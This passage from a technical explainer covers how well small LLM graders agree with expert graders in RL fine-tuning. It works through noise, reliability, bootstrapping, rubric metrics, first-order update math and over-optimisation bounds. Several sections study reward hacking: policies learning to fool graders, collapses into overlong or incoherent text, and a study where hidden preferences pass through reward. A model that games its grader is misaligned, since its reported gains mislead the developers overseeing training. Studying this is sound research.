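Two graders with the same standards will not reach a correlation of 1 if their scores vary from one grading to the next. Opus 4.1's repeated scores for a story vary by 4 to 5 points, so even two sets of its own scores would correlate imperfectly.

The size of this effect depends on how much the outputs really differ. Suppose the stories written for one prompt have true scores with a standard deviation of 6 points, the expert's random error is 4.5 points, and the policy-sized grader's is 9. These numbers are invented, apart from the expert's error, which matches Opus 4.1's. The *reliability* of a set of scores is the share of its variance that isn't random error:

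$$\text{reliability of the expert} = \frac{6^2}{6^2 + 4.5^2} = 0.64 \qquad \text{reliability of the grader} = \frac{6^2}{6^2 + 9^2} = 0.31$$

If the two graders' errors are independent, the correlation that the developer observes is the correlation between their stable opinions multiplied by the square root of the product of the reliabilities. A grader with no bias at all would show

$$r = 1 \times \sqrt{0.64 \times 0.31} = 0.44$$

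Averaging six gradings per story reduces the grader's random variance from 81 to 13.5, which raises its reliability to 0.73 and its correlation with the expert to 0.68. Averaging more gradings could not raise the correlation above 0.80, because the expert's own noise remains. To exceed that limit, the developer would need the expert to grade each story more than once.

Suppose a second grader is equally noisy but also has a bias, unrelated to quality, that varies from story to story with a standard deviation of 6 points. With one grading per story, its correlation is 0.39, close to the unbiased grader's 0.44. With six gradings, it is 0.52, compared with 0.68 for the unbiased grader, and with very many it levels off at 0.57. A developer who grades each output only once can therefore mistake a biased grader for one that is merely noisy. Averaging more gradings would mostly fix the noisy grader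 but would not remove the bias from the second. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, averaging repeated calls likewise made a judge's essay scores stable but no more accurate.

The developer can estimate all of these quantities by having both graders score a few dozen outputs several times. The variation between repeated scores of the same output gives each grader's random error. The expert's true variance is the total variance of its scores within a prompt minus its random variance. To estimate how well the graders' scores would agree without random error, the developer divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the graders' reliabilities. This gives 0.71 for the biased grader above.

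The corrected figure is useful for comparing graders or prompts. The uncorrected figure better describes the reward the policy will receive, provided the grader's scores are averaged over as many gradings as the training run will use. Ye and Benton resampled the policy-sized grader's scores in this way when they compared them with the expert's, and note that resampling raises the agreement, so their correlations are not directly comparable with those from studies that grade each output once.

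Disagreement among human experts further lowers the highest correlation a grader can reach. In *BenGER*, the highest and lowest human scores for the same legal solution were 23.9 points apart on average. Averaging the reviewers' scores helped considerably, giving a reliability of 0.84. Even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only about 0.92 with those averages, so GPT-5.4-mini's 0.76 is closer to the maximum than it first appears. A developer with one human expert and one grade per output should expect a lower maximum and shouldn't reject a grader simply because its correlation is well below 1.

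### How many expert grades it takes

Ye and Benton found that a clean measurement takes on the order of 1,000 expert scores. They used 800 in the story task (16 stories for each of 50 prompts) and 960 in the plan task (16 plans for each of 60 proposals). A human expert would need about a month of full-time work to give 1,000 scores.

They calculated the uncertainty with a *hierarchical bootstrap*, which imitates repeating the whole study. A developer can carry it out in four steps:

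1. Draw 50 prompts at random from the 50 in the sample, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each prompt drawn, draw 16 of its outputs in the same way, keeping the two graders' scores for each output together.
3. Calculate the within-prompt correlation for each drawn prompt and average the results.
4. Repeat this a thousand times or more and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

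The 800 outputs are not independent, because a grader that misunderstands a prompt will tend to misjudge every output for it. An ordinary bootstrap would resample them as if they were independent. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic reward checkers, cites one case in which a checker's failures had an intraclass correlation of 0.53 across eight attempts at the same problem. At that level, eight verdicts carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The survey notes that the shared difficulty of a problem may explain part of the correlation, but the sample still holds less information than its size suggests.

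A rough calculation shows that a hundred grades are too few. Suppose the true within-prompt correlation averages 0.4 and varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 10 outputs for each of 10 prompts, the 95% interval is about ±0.21, so the measured correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. With 16 outputs for each of 50 prompts, the interval is about ±0.08. If the developer can collect a few more grades, new prompts are usually more useful than more outputs for the old ones, because only new prompts average out the variation between prompts.

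Ye and Benton plot their correlations instead of listing them, but say that the zero-shot grader's scores correlate positively with the expert's, and that the correlation varies by about 0.1 in either direction across grading prompts for the same grader. A sample of 800 is large enough to detect differences of that size, at least between the best and worst prompts, but a sample of 100 mostly isn't.

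Comparing several candidate graders takes no additional expert time, since they can all score the same outputs. In the story task, Ye and Benton tested 20 grading prompts against one set of expert scores and combined the best three. Using the same outputs also makes the comparison more precise, because an unusual set of stories affects all the candidates. But the best of the 20 prompts probably benefited a little from luck, so its measured correlation is probably too high. To get an unbiased estimate, a developer needs expert scores on new outputs.

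Agreement should be measured on outputs from the policy about to be trained. *BenGER* includes a statistical test of whether a judge could replace a human reviewer. When the reference was the expert who had created the material, GPT-5.4-mini passed the test on solutions written by people but failed it on solutions written by language models. A developer who had checked the grader only on existing human work would have missed that failure.

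If a company hosts the expert model, it can change the model between two measurements. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that an upgrade within one model family moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale, and that one model version became unavailable midway through the study. It recommends fixing the version and regularly rescoring a small set of essays. Rescoring a set of 20 detected four of the five shifts. Without these precautions, the developer may see the correlation fall during a training run and blame the policy-sized grader for a change in the expert.

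### Yes-or-no criteria

When the grader checks a rubric, the developer can also compare single verdicts. Suppose a physician and a grader each judge the same 200 criteria:

| | Physician: met | Physician: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 114 | 40 |
| Grader: not met | 6 | 40 |

*Agreement* is the share of the grader's verdicts that match the stronger grader's, here 154 of 200, or 77%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of unmet criteria that the grader passes, here 40 of 80, or 50%. The *false-negative rate* is the share of met criteria that it fails, here 6 of 120, or 5%. The agreement rate alone doesn't show that this grader does no better than chance on unmet criteria.

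Some studies report false positives as a share of all verdicts, which gives a smaller number (20% in this example). The 37.1% that Mahmoud and colleagues found for Qwen3-30B-A3B is such a share, so the model's false-positive rate as defined here must have been higher.

Macro-F1 is harder to inflate by passing everything. The F1 score for "met" is twice the number of criteria that both call met, divided by the sum of the numbers that each calls met:

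$$F_1(\text{met}) = \frac{2 \times 114}{154 + 120} = 0.83 \qquad F_1(\text{not met}) = \frac{2 \times 40}{46 + 80} = 0.63$$

Macro-F1, the average of the two F1 scores, is 0.73. A grader that always answered "met" would agree with the physician on 60% of the verdicts but have a macro-F1 of only 0.38, because its F1 score for "not met" would be zero. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement two graders would reach by chance given their overall pass rates. It is 0.48 for the grader in the table and 0 for the one that always answers "met". In *BenGER*, GPT-5.4-mini and the human reviewers had a kappa of 0.60 on whether a solution passed.

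Youden's $J$, which Gupta and Joshi use, may be the most informative single number for training. It is 1 minus the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. If the grader's mistakes depend only on whether the criterion is met, they multiply the average difference in reward between meeting it and missing it by $J$. Here $J$ is 0.45, so meeting a criterion raises the average reward by a little under half of the intended amount. A $J$ of zero means that the verdicts carry no information, and a negative $J$ means that the grader passes responses that miss the criterion more often than responses that meet it. None of these numbers shows whether the mistakes follow a pattern that the policy could learn, such as passing responses because they are confidently worded.

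HealthBench's meta-evaluation gives the clearest comparison between human experts and a policy-sized grader that developers have used in training. Qwen3-32B scored a macro-F1 of 0.670, not far below GPT-4.1's 0.709. Ye and colleagues found that two larger open models scored in between, a newer version of Qwen3-235B at 0.681 and Kimi K2 at 0.693. If physicians had marked half of the criteria as met and each grader erred equally often in both directions, macro-F1 would equal the rate of agreement with physicians, which would be 67% for Qwen3-32B, 71% for GPT-4.1 and 50% for a coin toss.

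The small grader therefore looks like a good replacement for the large one, but the large one's grades still differ noticeably from the physicians', probably partly because the physicians disagree with each other. After training on its own scores, Qwen3-32B scored higher in this test than the physicians' average on two of the benchmark's themes, global health and responding under uncertainty.

A macro-F1 can't be converted into a within-prompt correlation without more information. Under the assumptions above, a grader with a macro-F1 of 0.67 has a $J$ of 0.34. If it grades answers on 11 independent criteria, each met by half of the answers, its total scores have a correlation of 0.34 with the physician's. If good answers tend to meet many criteria at once, with a correlation of 0.2 between any two criteria, the correlation between the total scores rises to about 0.53. A developer who plans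 to use GRPO should therefore also add up the points for each answer and calculate the correlation between the grader's totals and the physician's.

### A 7-billion-parameter model against GPT-4o-mini

*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, Cornell University, 2026) contains the most detailed published measurement of within-prompt agreement for a model that grades its own outputs. Its method, POP, uses one small model for every step. For medical questions, Qwen2.5-7B reads a medical article and writes a question based on it. It then writes 32 answers, writes a rubric of up to five criteria with the article in view, and gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 points per criterion. The answers with the highest and lowest weighted scores form a pair, unless their lengths differ by more than 100 words. The model learns from these pairs by direct preference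 optimisation.

After filtering, 1,381 questions remained, with about 11 usable answers each. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write its own rubrics for the same questions and score the same answers. The Spearman correlation between the two models' scores, calculated for each question and then averaged, was 0.34 when Qwen2.5-7B saw the article while writing its rubric and 0.33 when it didn't. GPT-4o-mini scored Qwen2.5-7B's top-ranked answer at least as high as its bottom-ranked answer on 85% of questions with the article and 82% without it.

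The 85% agreement largely follows from the 0.34 correlation, though it sounds much better. If the scores are normally distributed, a grader with this correlation puts two randomly chosen answers in the expert's order only about 61% of the time. The best and worst of 11 answers are likely to differ a lot in quality, so the same grader orders about 80% of those pairs correctly. Huang and colleagues also count ties as successes, which may explain much of the remaining difference. Their training results fit this explanation, since training on randomly chosen pairs, with the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one, worked less well than training on the best and worst answers.

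This matters for applying the result to GRPO, which uses every output in the group. Most comparisons in a group are between answers of middling quality, where a grader with a correlation of 0.34 often makes mistakes. Huang and colleagues make the same point and expect algorithms such as GRPO to gain more from a stronger grader than their own algorithm did.

In their setup, better agreement didn't help. They had the model grade each answer by comparing it twice with an answer of median length, reversing the order the second time. This raised the Spearman correlation from 0.34 to 0.44, but the first-ranked answer still matched or beat the last-ranked one 84% of the time, and the trained model did no better on HealthBench. They also let GPT-4o-mini write the rubrics and grade the answers used for training, and again the trained model was not significantly better. They conclude that the first-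 and last-ranked answers were already mostly right. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o-mini was not a much better judge.

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, is a weak stand-in for an expert, but Huang and colleagues treat its ranking as correct. Some of the disagreement must be GPT-4o-mini's error, and some comes from the two models having written different rubrics. When Qwen2.5-7B graded with GPT-4o-mini's rubrics, the first-ranked answer came out at least level for 90% of questions instead of 85%. Poor grading by Qwen2.5-7B therefore can't fully explain the low correlation.

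A second test used rubrics that physicians had written for HealthBench. Qwen2.5-7B had no article to consult, and the Spearman correlation fell to 0.27, with the first-ranked answer at least level for 79% of questions. GPT-4o-mini still graded the answers against the physicians' rubrics. Huang and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because most of the criteria are simple to check, but the test doesn't directly compare Qwen2.5-7B with physicians' own judgements.

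Training on these imperfect rankings nevertheless improved the models on every benchmark. The table also includes the instruction-tuned version of the same model, and separate runs for creative writing and for following instructions:

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B before | After | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (500 questions) | 26.7 | 29.6 | 40.4 | 41.1 |
| Creative Writing V3 | 42.3 | 44.3 | 59.8 | 62.6 |
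| IFEval | 31.8 | 36.7 | 70.3 | 72.3 |
| ArenaHard | 12.3 | 16.2 | 50.1 | 53.8 |

The gains on ArenaHard, a test of general requests, are clear. Some other gains are small compared with their uncertainty. The base model gained two points in creative writing, the task closest to Ye and Benton's stories, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. That error reflects only repeated evaluation of one trained model. GPT-4.1-mini judged every benchmark except IFEval, which a program can check.

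The runs were also short. Each model trained on its pairs once, and the model wrote and graded all the answers before training began, so the policy could not produce new kinds of answers during training and learn from their scores. A correlation of about 0.3 was enough for a modest improvement under those conditions, but this is weaker evidence that it would be enough for a run of a thousand updates with fresh grading at each one.

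### Choosing a grader on 40 outputs

Few developers collect a thousand reference scores before choosing a grader. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 40 answers to choose one of five candidate graders for all its experiments. The experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with a reward that checks whether an answer satisfies its rubric and whether each sentence is, roughly speaking, necessary and factually correct.

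They drew the 40 answers at random from the untrained policy's responses to medical questions. As the reference they took the majority verdict of three frontier models, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. They then calculated each candidate's Pearson correlation with the reference on five kinds of judgement and averaged the five:

| Judgement | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4.1 Mini | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
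|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric satisfied | 0.591 | 0.639 | 0.606 | 0.735 | 0.719 |
| Overall preference | 0.796 | 0.846 | 0.825 | 0.849 | 0.853 |
| Necessity | 0.348 | 0.447 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.534 |
| Factual correctness | 0.350 | 0.579 | 0.677 | 0.542 | 0.703 |
| Cut-off for necessity | 0.679 | 0.711 | 0.688 | 0.780 | 0.760 |
| **Average** | 0.553 | 0.644 | 0.672 | 0.696 | 0.714 |

They chose Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which averaged 0.714. It has five times as many parameters as the policy, so it is not strictly policy-sized, but it takes little compute to run because it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token.

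The sample is too small to establish that the winner was the best of the five candidates. Overall preference has one judgement per answer, and a correlation of 0.85 from 40 answers has a 95% interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.92, which contains all five candidates' results. Necessity probably had several hundred judgements, since another sample of 40 answers that Ryu and colleagues describe contained 723 sentence-like units. But units from the same answer are related. If their verdicts had an intraclass correlation of 0.2, 723 units would be equivalent to about 160 independent ones, and the winner's result of 0.534 would have a margin of error of about 0.11. Comparing the candidates on the same answers reduces the uncertainty about their differences, but Ryu and colleagues give no intervals for either measure.

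The winner's average is 0.018 higher than the runner-up's, almost entirely because of factual correctness. The runner-up, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, did better on three of the five kinds of judgement, including whether an answer satisfied the rubric. On these scores, it would have been the better choice for a plain rubric reward, which needs only that judgement. The average weights all five kinds equally, although no single reward in the experiments did.

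The choice was still reasonable. The table is good evidence against gpt-oss-20b, which came last on every kind of judgement, and choosing the smaller of two similar models saved computing time. The breakdown was also more useful than the average because it showed that all the candidates were poor at judging necessity, so Ryu and colleagues developed a different way of measuring it.

The reference and the sample each had a weakness that more answers alone would not fix. The reference was a majority vote of three frontier models, which can all make the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges made such similar errors that their votes were worth about two independent ones, so three such judges may be little better than one. Ryu and colleagues drew their 40 answers from a collection of more than 12,000 questions, so nearly every answer must have been to a different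 question. The correlations for rubric satisfaction therefore include differences between questions, which GRPO ignores. Grading eight answers to each of 40 questions would have measured the within-prompt correlation directly. That would have taken 320 answers instead of 40, which is affordable when the reference graders are models.

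## Why a positive correlation predicts early improvement

A within-prompt correlation compares two graders' scores on existing outputs, but the developer wants to know how training will change the policy. Ye and Benton connect the two with a short calculation for a single update. If the graders' scores are positively correlated, a small step towards what the policy-sized grader rewards should also raise the expert's average score.

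### One update, step by step

For one prompt $x$, the expert's expected score is the average over possible outputs $y$, each weighted by the probability $\pi$ that the policy writes it:

$$J_{\text{exp}} = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R_{\text{exp}}(x, y)$$

An update changes the probabilities but not the score the expert would give to any particular output, so

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} = \sum_y \Delta\pi(y \mid x)\, R_{\text{exp}}(x, y)$$

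Ye and Benton then make an approximation. They suppose that the update changes each output's probability in proportion to its advantage under the policy-sized grader:

$$\Delta\pi(y \mid x) \approx \eta\, \pi(y \mid x)\, A_{\text{pr}}(x, y)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far one update moves the probabilities. Substituting this into the previous line gives

$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[R_{\text{exp}}\, A_{\text{pr}}\right]$$

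The expected change is therefore the learning rate times the average product of the expert's score and the grader's advantage. Advantages average zero, so this average product is the covariance between the two, which equals their correlation times both standard deviations. The learning rate and the standard deviations are positive, so the change has the same sign as the correlation.

Suppose the policy writes four outputs with equal probability, $\eta$ is 0.01, and the advantages are centred but not divided by their spread:

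| Expert's score | Grader's score | Advantage | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | −15 | 0.25 | 0.2125 |
| 50 | 70 | +5 | 0.25 | 0.2625 |
| 60 | 60 | −5 | 0.25 | 0.2375 |
| 70 | 80 | +15 | 0.25 | 0.2875 |

The Pearson and Spearman correlations are both 0.8. The average product is 100, so the formula predicts a gain of 1 point, and the expert's mean rises from 55 to 56. The grader ranks the middle two outputs in the wrong order, which makes the one worth 50 more likely and the one worth 60 less likely. That mistake lowers the mean by 0.125 points, but the best and worst outputs together raise it by 1.125.

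An update on the expert's scores would have raised the mean by 1.25 points. An update on the grader's scores achieves 80% of that gain, which matches the correlation of 0.8 because the two sets of scores have the same spread. This calculation covers only the first update, so it doesn't show that a grader with a correlation of 0.8 will recover 80% of the performance gap.

The average correlation can also be misleading when there are several prompts. GRPO gives the grader's advantages the same spread on every prompt, so each prompt's contribution to the change in the expert's mean score is its correlation times the standard deviation of the expert's scores. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 on a prompt where that standard deviation is 2 points, and −0.3 on one where it is 10. The average correlation is 0.25, but the contributions are 1.6 and −3, so the expert's mean falls. A developer can check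 for this using the same data, by averaging the products of the expert's raw scores and the grader's advantages.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes small steps, outputs whose probabilities change independently, and a correlation measured on the current policy.

If $\eta$ were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the formula would give the worst output in the table a negative probability. Real updates can't do that, but with large steps the gain is no longer proportional to the size of the step. Each of Ye and Benton's updates is small, with a learning rate of $7 \times 10^{-7}$ and a cap on the size of the gradient, but the policy can still change a lot over hundreds of updates.

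The second assumption is less realistic because all outputs depend on the same network weights. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a simplified model in which each output has a list of features. The change in an output's logit, the raw number that the policy converts into a probability, depends on both its own advantage and the advantages of outputs with similar features. If the grader gives a high score to a story that ends with a reflection on time, the update also makes such endings more likely in stories that the grader has never scored.

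Even when no two outputs share features, a positive correlation doesn't guarantee a gain. In the model that Shang and colleagues analyse, an output's logit then changes in proportion to its advantage times its current probability, so common outputs move faster than rare ones. Consider three outputs:

| Probability | Expert's score | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 65 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 40 | 55 |
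| 0.2 | 65 | 80 |

The correlation is 0.25, so Ye and Benton's approximation predicts a gain. But under the other rule, the common output loses probability so quickly that the bad output gains a little, and the expert's mean grade falls slightly. No single 1,000-word story has a probability of 0.6, but a stock plot might well account for 60% of a small model's stories.

The third assumption is that the sample comes from the current policy. If the policy in the first example stopped writing the output worth 40, the correlation among the other three would be 0.5 instead of 0.8, even though neither grader had changed. The developer would have to measure the correlation again to notice.

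Testing a grader on another model's outputs can be just as misleading. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models, networks that score outputs, on different mixtures of data. A larger, high-quality reward model served as the expert. The reward model trained only on the policy's own outputs correctly ranked 66% of pairs of the policy's outputs and 63% of pairs from an existing dataset. The one trained only on the dataset correctly ranked 59% and 76%. A developer who tested them on the dataset would have chosen the second, but Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

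### Why the spread of the scores matters

A grader can rank every output correctly and still improve the policy slowly. If the scores from the grader in the first example had a tenth of their spread, both correlations would still be 0.8, but with centred advantages the expert's mean score would rise by 0.1 points instead of 1.

Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define *reward variance* as the variance of a grader's scores over the outputs the policy is likely to write for a prompt. They then prove a lower bound on the time training takes to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so a thousandfold reduction in variance raises it tenfold. It applies to the expert's reward as well as the grader's. Training with a perfectly accurate grader can therefore be arbitrarily slow if the grader gives nearly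 equal scores to all the likely outputs, and training with a much less accurate grader can be faster.

The variance also depends on the policy. A grader that separates a weak model's stories well might give every story from a stronger model about 85. Razin and colleagues prove that the best grader for one policy can therefore be a bad choice for another.

To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, with each of their five reward models. They also built a grader that ranked outputs exactly as the expert did but gave them scores that were closer together. All scores were on a common scale.

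| Grader | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained reward models | 0.314 to 0.630 | 59 to 66% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |
| The expert itself | 0.256 | 100% |

The grader with perfect ranking raised the expert's reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in expert reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy. Its correlation with the average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.94. These coefficients are rough because there were only a few graders, and Razin and colleagues had deliberately made one of them accurate but slow.

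In the first couple of passes, a trained reward model worked better than the expert's own scores. With longer training, the expert reward levelled off sooner under the reward models than under the expert's scores, and sometimes fell. A wide spread in the reward model's scores therefore speeds up early learning, but it doesn't make up for poor accuracy later.

These runs used an algorithm that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation. GRPO does, so it would completely undo a tenfold compression of the score differences if the scores contained no noise. With noise, the division enlarges the random differences along with the real ones. Suppose an unbiased grader's scores have a random error of 3.7 points after averaging. If its real differences between stories have a standard deviation of 6 points, noise reduces its correlation with the expert to 85% of the noise-free value. If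 the grader compresses those differences to 1.5 points and the noise stays the same, the correlation drops to 38% of the noise-free value, and the expected gain from the first update falls by more than half.

*Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes the same problem in a different kind of training. When the rewards in a group are nearly equal, the useful differences between them are about as small as the grader's ordinary noise. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't help, because it multiplies the noise too. Razin and colleagues tried this scaling in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as before.

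Gradient clipping is another reason why larger rewards may change nothing. In the GRPO runs of *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), every nonzero gradient had a norm between 2 and 38, which clipping reduced to 1. A bonus added to the reward could therefore affect training only by changing the relative sizes of the advantages. Ye and Benton also clip gradients to a norm of 1 in the story task.

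Ties are the extreme case of low spread. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared graders that answered true or false for each rubric criterion with ones that rated it from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of tied pairs in all eight settings and produced the better policy in 10 of 16 comparisons.

With GPT-OSS-20B as the grader, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four settings but gave better policies in seven of eight comparisons. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which is much closer in size to the 1.5- and 1.7-billion-parameter policies, ratings gave better policies in only three of eight. Many of the differences were within the variation between repeated runs. A finer scale seems to help only when the grader can use the extra levels consistently, and a policy-sized grader may not be able to.

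The uncorrected correlation already includes the loss from noise and, if tied groups count as zero, the loss from ties.

### How well the prediction held up

Training on the zero-shot grader's positively correlated scores raised the expert's reward at first, as the calculation predicts. But Ye and Benton saw runs in which the expert's reward was falling while the correlation was still positive. They conclude that training on a positively correlated grader sometimes, but not always, raises the expert's reward.

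They also tested a version of the calculation that doesn't assume independent outputs. At each update, they computed the gradient that the expert's scores would have produced and multiplied it by the actual change in the policy's weights to predict the change in the expert's reward. They then added up these predictions and compared the resulting curve with the expert's measured reward. The predicted curve rose too fast, and it almost always pointed upwards, even while the measured reward was falling. At step 560 of one run it predicted a fall, but a much smaller one than occurred.

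The suggested explanation is that expert reward can fall much more suddenly than it rises. A policy improves gradually, but it can start to produce incoherent, invented or overlong text within a few updates. In one run, the reward dropped sharply around step 700 because the stories became extremely long and switched between languages.

An estimate based on a small batch could easily miss the start of such a collapse. Suppose one story in 500 is incoherent. A batch of 64 stories will contain none of these 88% of the time. If the policy then shifts so that one story in ten is incoherent, and the expert gives those stories 5 instead of 60, the expert's mean score drops by 5.5 points.

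A first-order calculation worked better in a separate experiment. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) trained small models with GRPO to write lists of invented syllables or numbers. The grader in the main experiments was a copy of the same model, prompted or fine-tuned to favour one animal. The lists never named the animal, but in some setups the policy's own preference shifted towards it. Kim and Choi predicted this shift from the covariance between the grader's standardised scores and a measure of how each list's probability was tied to the preference.

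When they recalculated the prediction at saved checkpoints, using the actual weight changes, it had the right sign in 59 of 60 intervals. Calculated only at the start, it could not predict which runs would shift most, even though each run lasted just 80 updates. This was partly because of the optimiser, AdamW, which rescales the update separately for each weight and let only about a fifth of the calculated push reach the preference in the median case. Ye and Benton train the story policy with Adam, a close relative, so their simple formula probably overstates each step too.

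Kim and Choi needed to know the weight changes before they could calculate the 59 correct signs, so the signs are not forecasts. They show that a first-order calculation can work well over short intervals if the developer keeps repeating it. But Ye and Benton's estimate also used fresh outputs during training and still predicted gains that didn't happen. Outdated measurements therefore can't be the whole explanation, which makes sudden collapses a more plausible cause. Kim and Choi's policies kept producing valid lists, so their calculation wasn't tested on a collapse.

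### Choosing between graders

The correlation is more useful for choosing between two similar graders than for predicting how much training with either will raise expert reward. When Ye and Benton trained Qwen3-8B with several rubric prompts, those with a higher initial correlation usually led to a higher peak in expert reward. They recommend choosing the grader with the higher correlation when the candidates come from similar procedures.

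The comparison is less reliable between different kinds of grader. Ye and Benton found some prompts with worked examples that correlated well with the expert, but the policy over-optimised against them sooner than against rubrics. For instance, a grader may match the expert on ordinary stories because they resemble its examples, but those examples may give it little guidance once the policy begins to write differently.

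Shang and colleagues found a weak relationship across a much more varied set. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models and compared the resulting gains with the reward models' ranking accuracy. The Spearman correlation was below 0.4 and in some settings negative. They argue that this is partly because accuracy counts every mistake equally. Wrongly ranking two outputs that both score below the policy's average usually does little harm, because neither becomes more likely. Adjusting accuracy to ignore such mistakes usually made it a better predictor of the gains, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

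*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) is more encouraging about how badly training goes wrong. Across 12 combinations of policy and grader, the better a grader was at telling right answers from wrong ones, the less the policy ended up fooling it (Spearman correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Each combination had only two to four runs, and all but one of the graders were at least as large as the policy. Better graders went with less damage in this experiment, but none of the 12 combinations detectably improved the policy's accuracy on new questions.

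Ye and Benton's recommendation is limited by their two tasks and few runs. They report that results differed more between methods than between repeated runs, but the difference between two similar rubrics would be smaller. If two rubrics differ by 0.05 in correlation and each gets one training run, the one with the lower correlation could easily produce the better result.

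## What the correlation does not measure

A within-prompt correlation is an average over the policy's current outputs. Training shifts the policy towards the outputs the grader scores highest, some of which score highly only because the grader overrates them. These overrated outputs barely affect the correlation while they are rare, but they can determine the result once training has made them common. The first-order argument avoids this problem only because a single small update leaves the mix of outputs nearly unchanged.

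### One overrated output in a hundred

Suppose a policy writes 100 different outputs with equal probability, and the expert gives them the scores 1 to 100. The policy-sized grader also uses the scores 1 to 100 and ranks the outputs in the same order, except that it puts the expert's worst output first. Every other output drops one place, so

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\,(99 \times 1^2 + 99^2)}{100\,(100^2 - 1)} = 0.94$$

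Real graders rarely agree this closely with an expert, but a policy that fully optimises this grader's score writes only the output the expert rates lowest.

Drawing $n$ outputs at random and keeping the one with the highest grader score imitates milder optimisation. The bad output is selected whenever it is drawn, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$.

| Draws | Chance of keeping the worst output | Grader's average score | Expert's average score |
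|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 80.5 | 77.6 |
| 16 | 15% | 94.6 | 80.8 |
| 64 | 47% | 98.9 | 52.5 |
| 256 | 92% | 99.9 | 8.5 |

The expert's average peaks at about 83 with nine or ten draws and is back where it started at about 68. The grader's average rises throughout, so it doesn't show this decline.

A developer who had both graders score 800 of these outputs would probably notice the problem, because about eight of them would be the bad one. If the bad output's probability were 1 in 10,000, a sample of 800 would miss it 92% of the time, and the measured correlation would then be perfect. A training run of 1,600 updates with 64 outputs each, however, would produce it about ten times even if its probability never rose, and GRPO would make it more likely each time it appeared.

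Ye and Benton found that the correlation fell during training, and that it tended to fall faster with graders that were easier to over-optimise. With the expert's own grading prompt, over-optimisation began within a few hundred updates, though the timing varied considerably between runs.

### How much improvement a correlation can guarantee

A correlation can guarantee some improvement if the policy stays close enough to where it started. To see how close, standardise both graders' scores so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the starting policy's outputs. If their Pearson correlation is $r$, the grader's score splits into two parts:

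$$Z_{\text{pr}} = r\,Z_{\text{exp}} + e$$

The remainder $e$ averages zero on the starting policy and has variance $1 - r^2$. Now average both sides over the trained policy's outputs. If $G_{\text{pr}}$ and $G_{\text{exp}}$ are the two gains, measured in starting standard deviations, then

$$G_{\text{exp}} = \frac{G_{\text{pr}} - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]}{r}$$

The developer knows $G_{\text{pr}}$ and has an estimate of $r$, but doesn't know the average of $e$ under the trained policy. Training can raise that average by making outputs with a large $e$ more common, and how much it can rise depends on how far the policy has moved.

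The *chi-squared divergence* measures that distance. For each output, take the proportional change in its probability, square it, and average the squares over the starting policy's outputs:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

It is 0 if the policy has not changed. It is 1 if the policy has doubled the probability of half its outputs and stopped producing the other half, and 99 if the policy now writes only one of 100 outputs that were equally likely before.

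Since $e$ averages zero on the starting policy, its average under the trained policy equals the starting policy's average of $e$ times the proportional change in probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares, which here is $\sqrt{(1 - r^2)\chi^2}$. Therefore

$$G_{\text{exp}} \ge \frac{G_{\text{pr}} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

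Suppose the grader's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the expert's, and training raises the grader's average score by one standard deviation. If the trained policy's chi-squared divergence from the starting policy is 1, the expert's average score is guaranteed to rise by 0.27. The guaranteed gain falls to zero at a divergence of 1.33, and at 1.5 the expert's average may be lower than it was before training.

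In the 100-output example, full optimisation gives a grader gain of 1.71 and a chi-squared of 99. The expert's average falls by 1.71, and the bound allows a fall of up to 1.77. Keeping the best of four draws gives a chi-squared of about 1.3. The bound then guarantees that the expert's average rises by at least 0.70, and it actually rises by 0.94.

A slightly sharper bound follows from the same quantities, because movement that raised the grader's score can't also have gone entirely into hidden errors:

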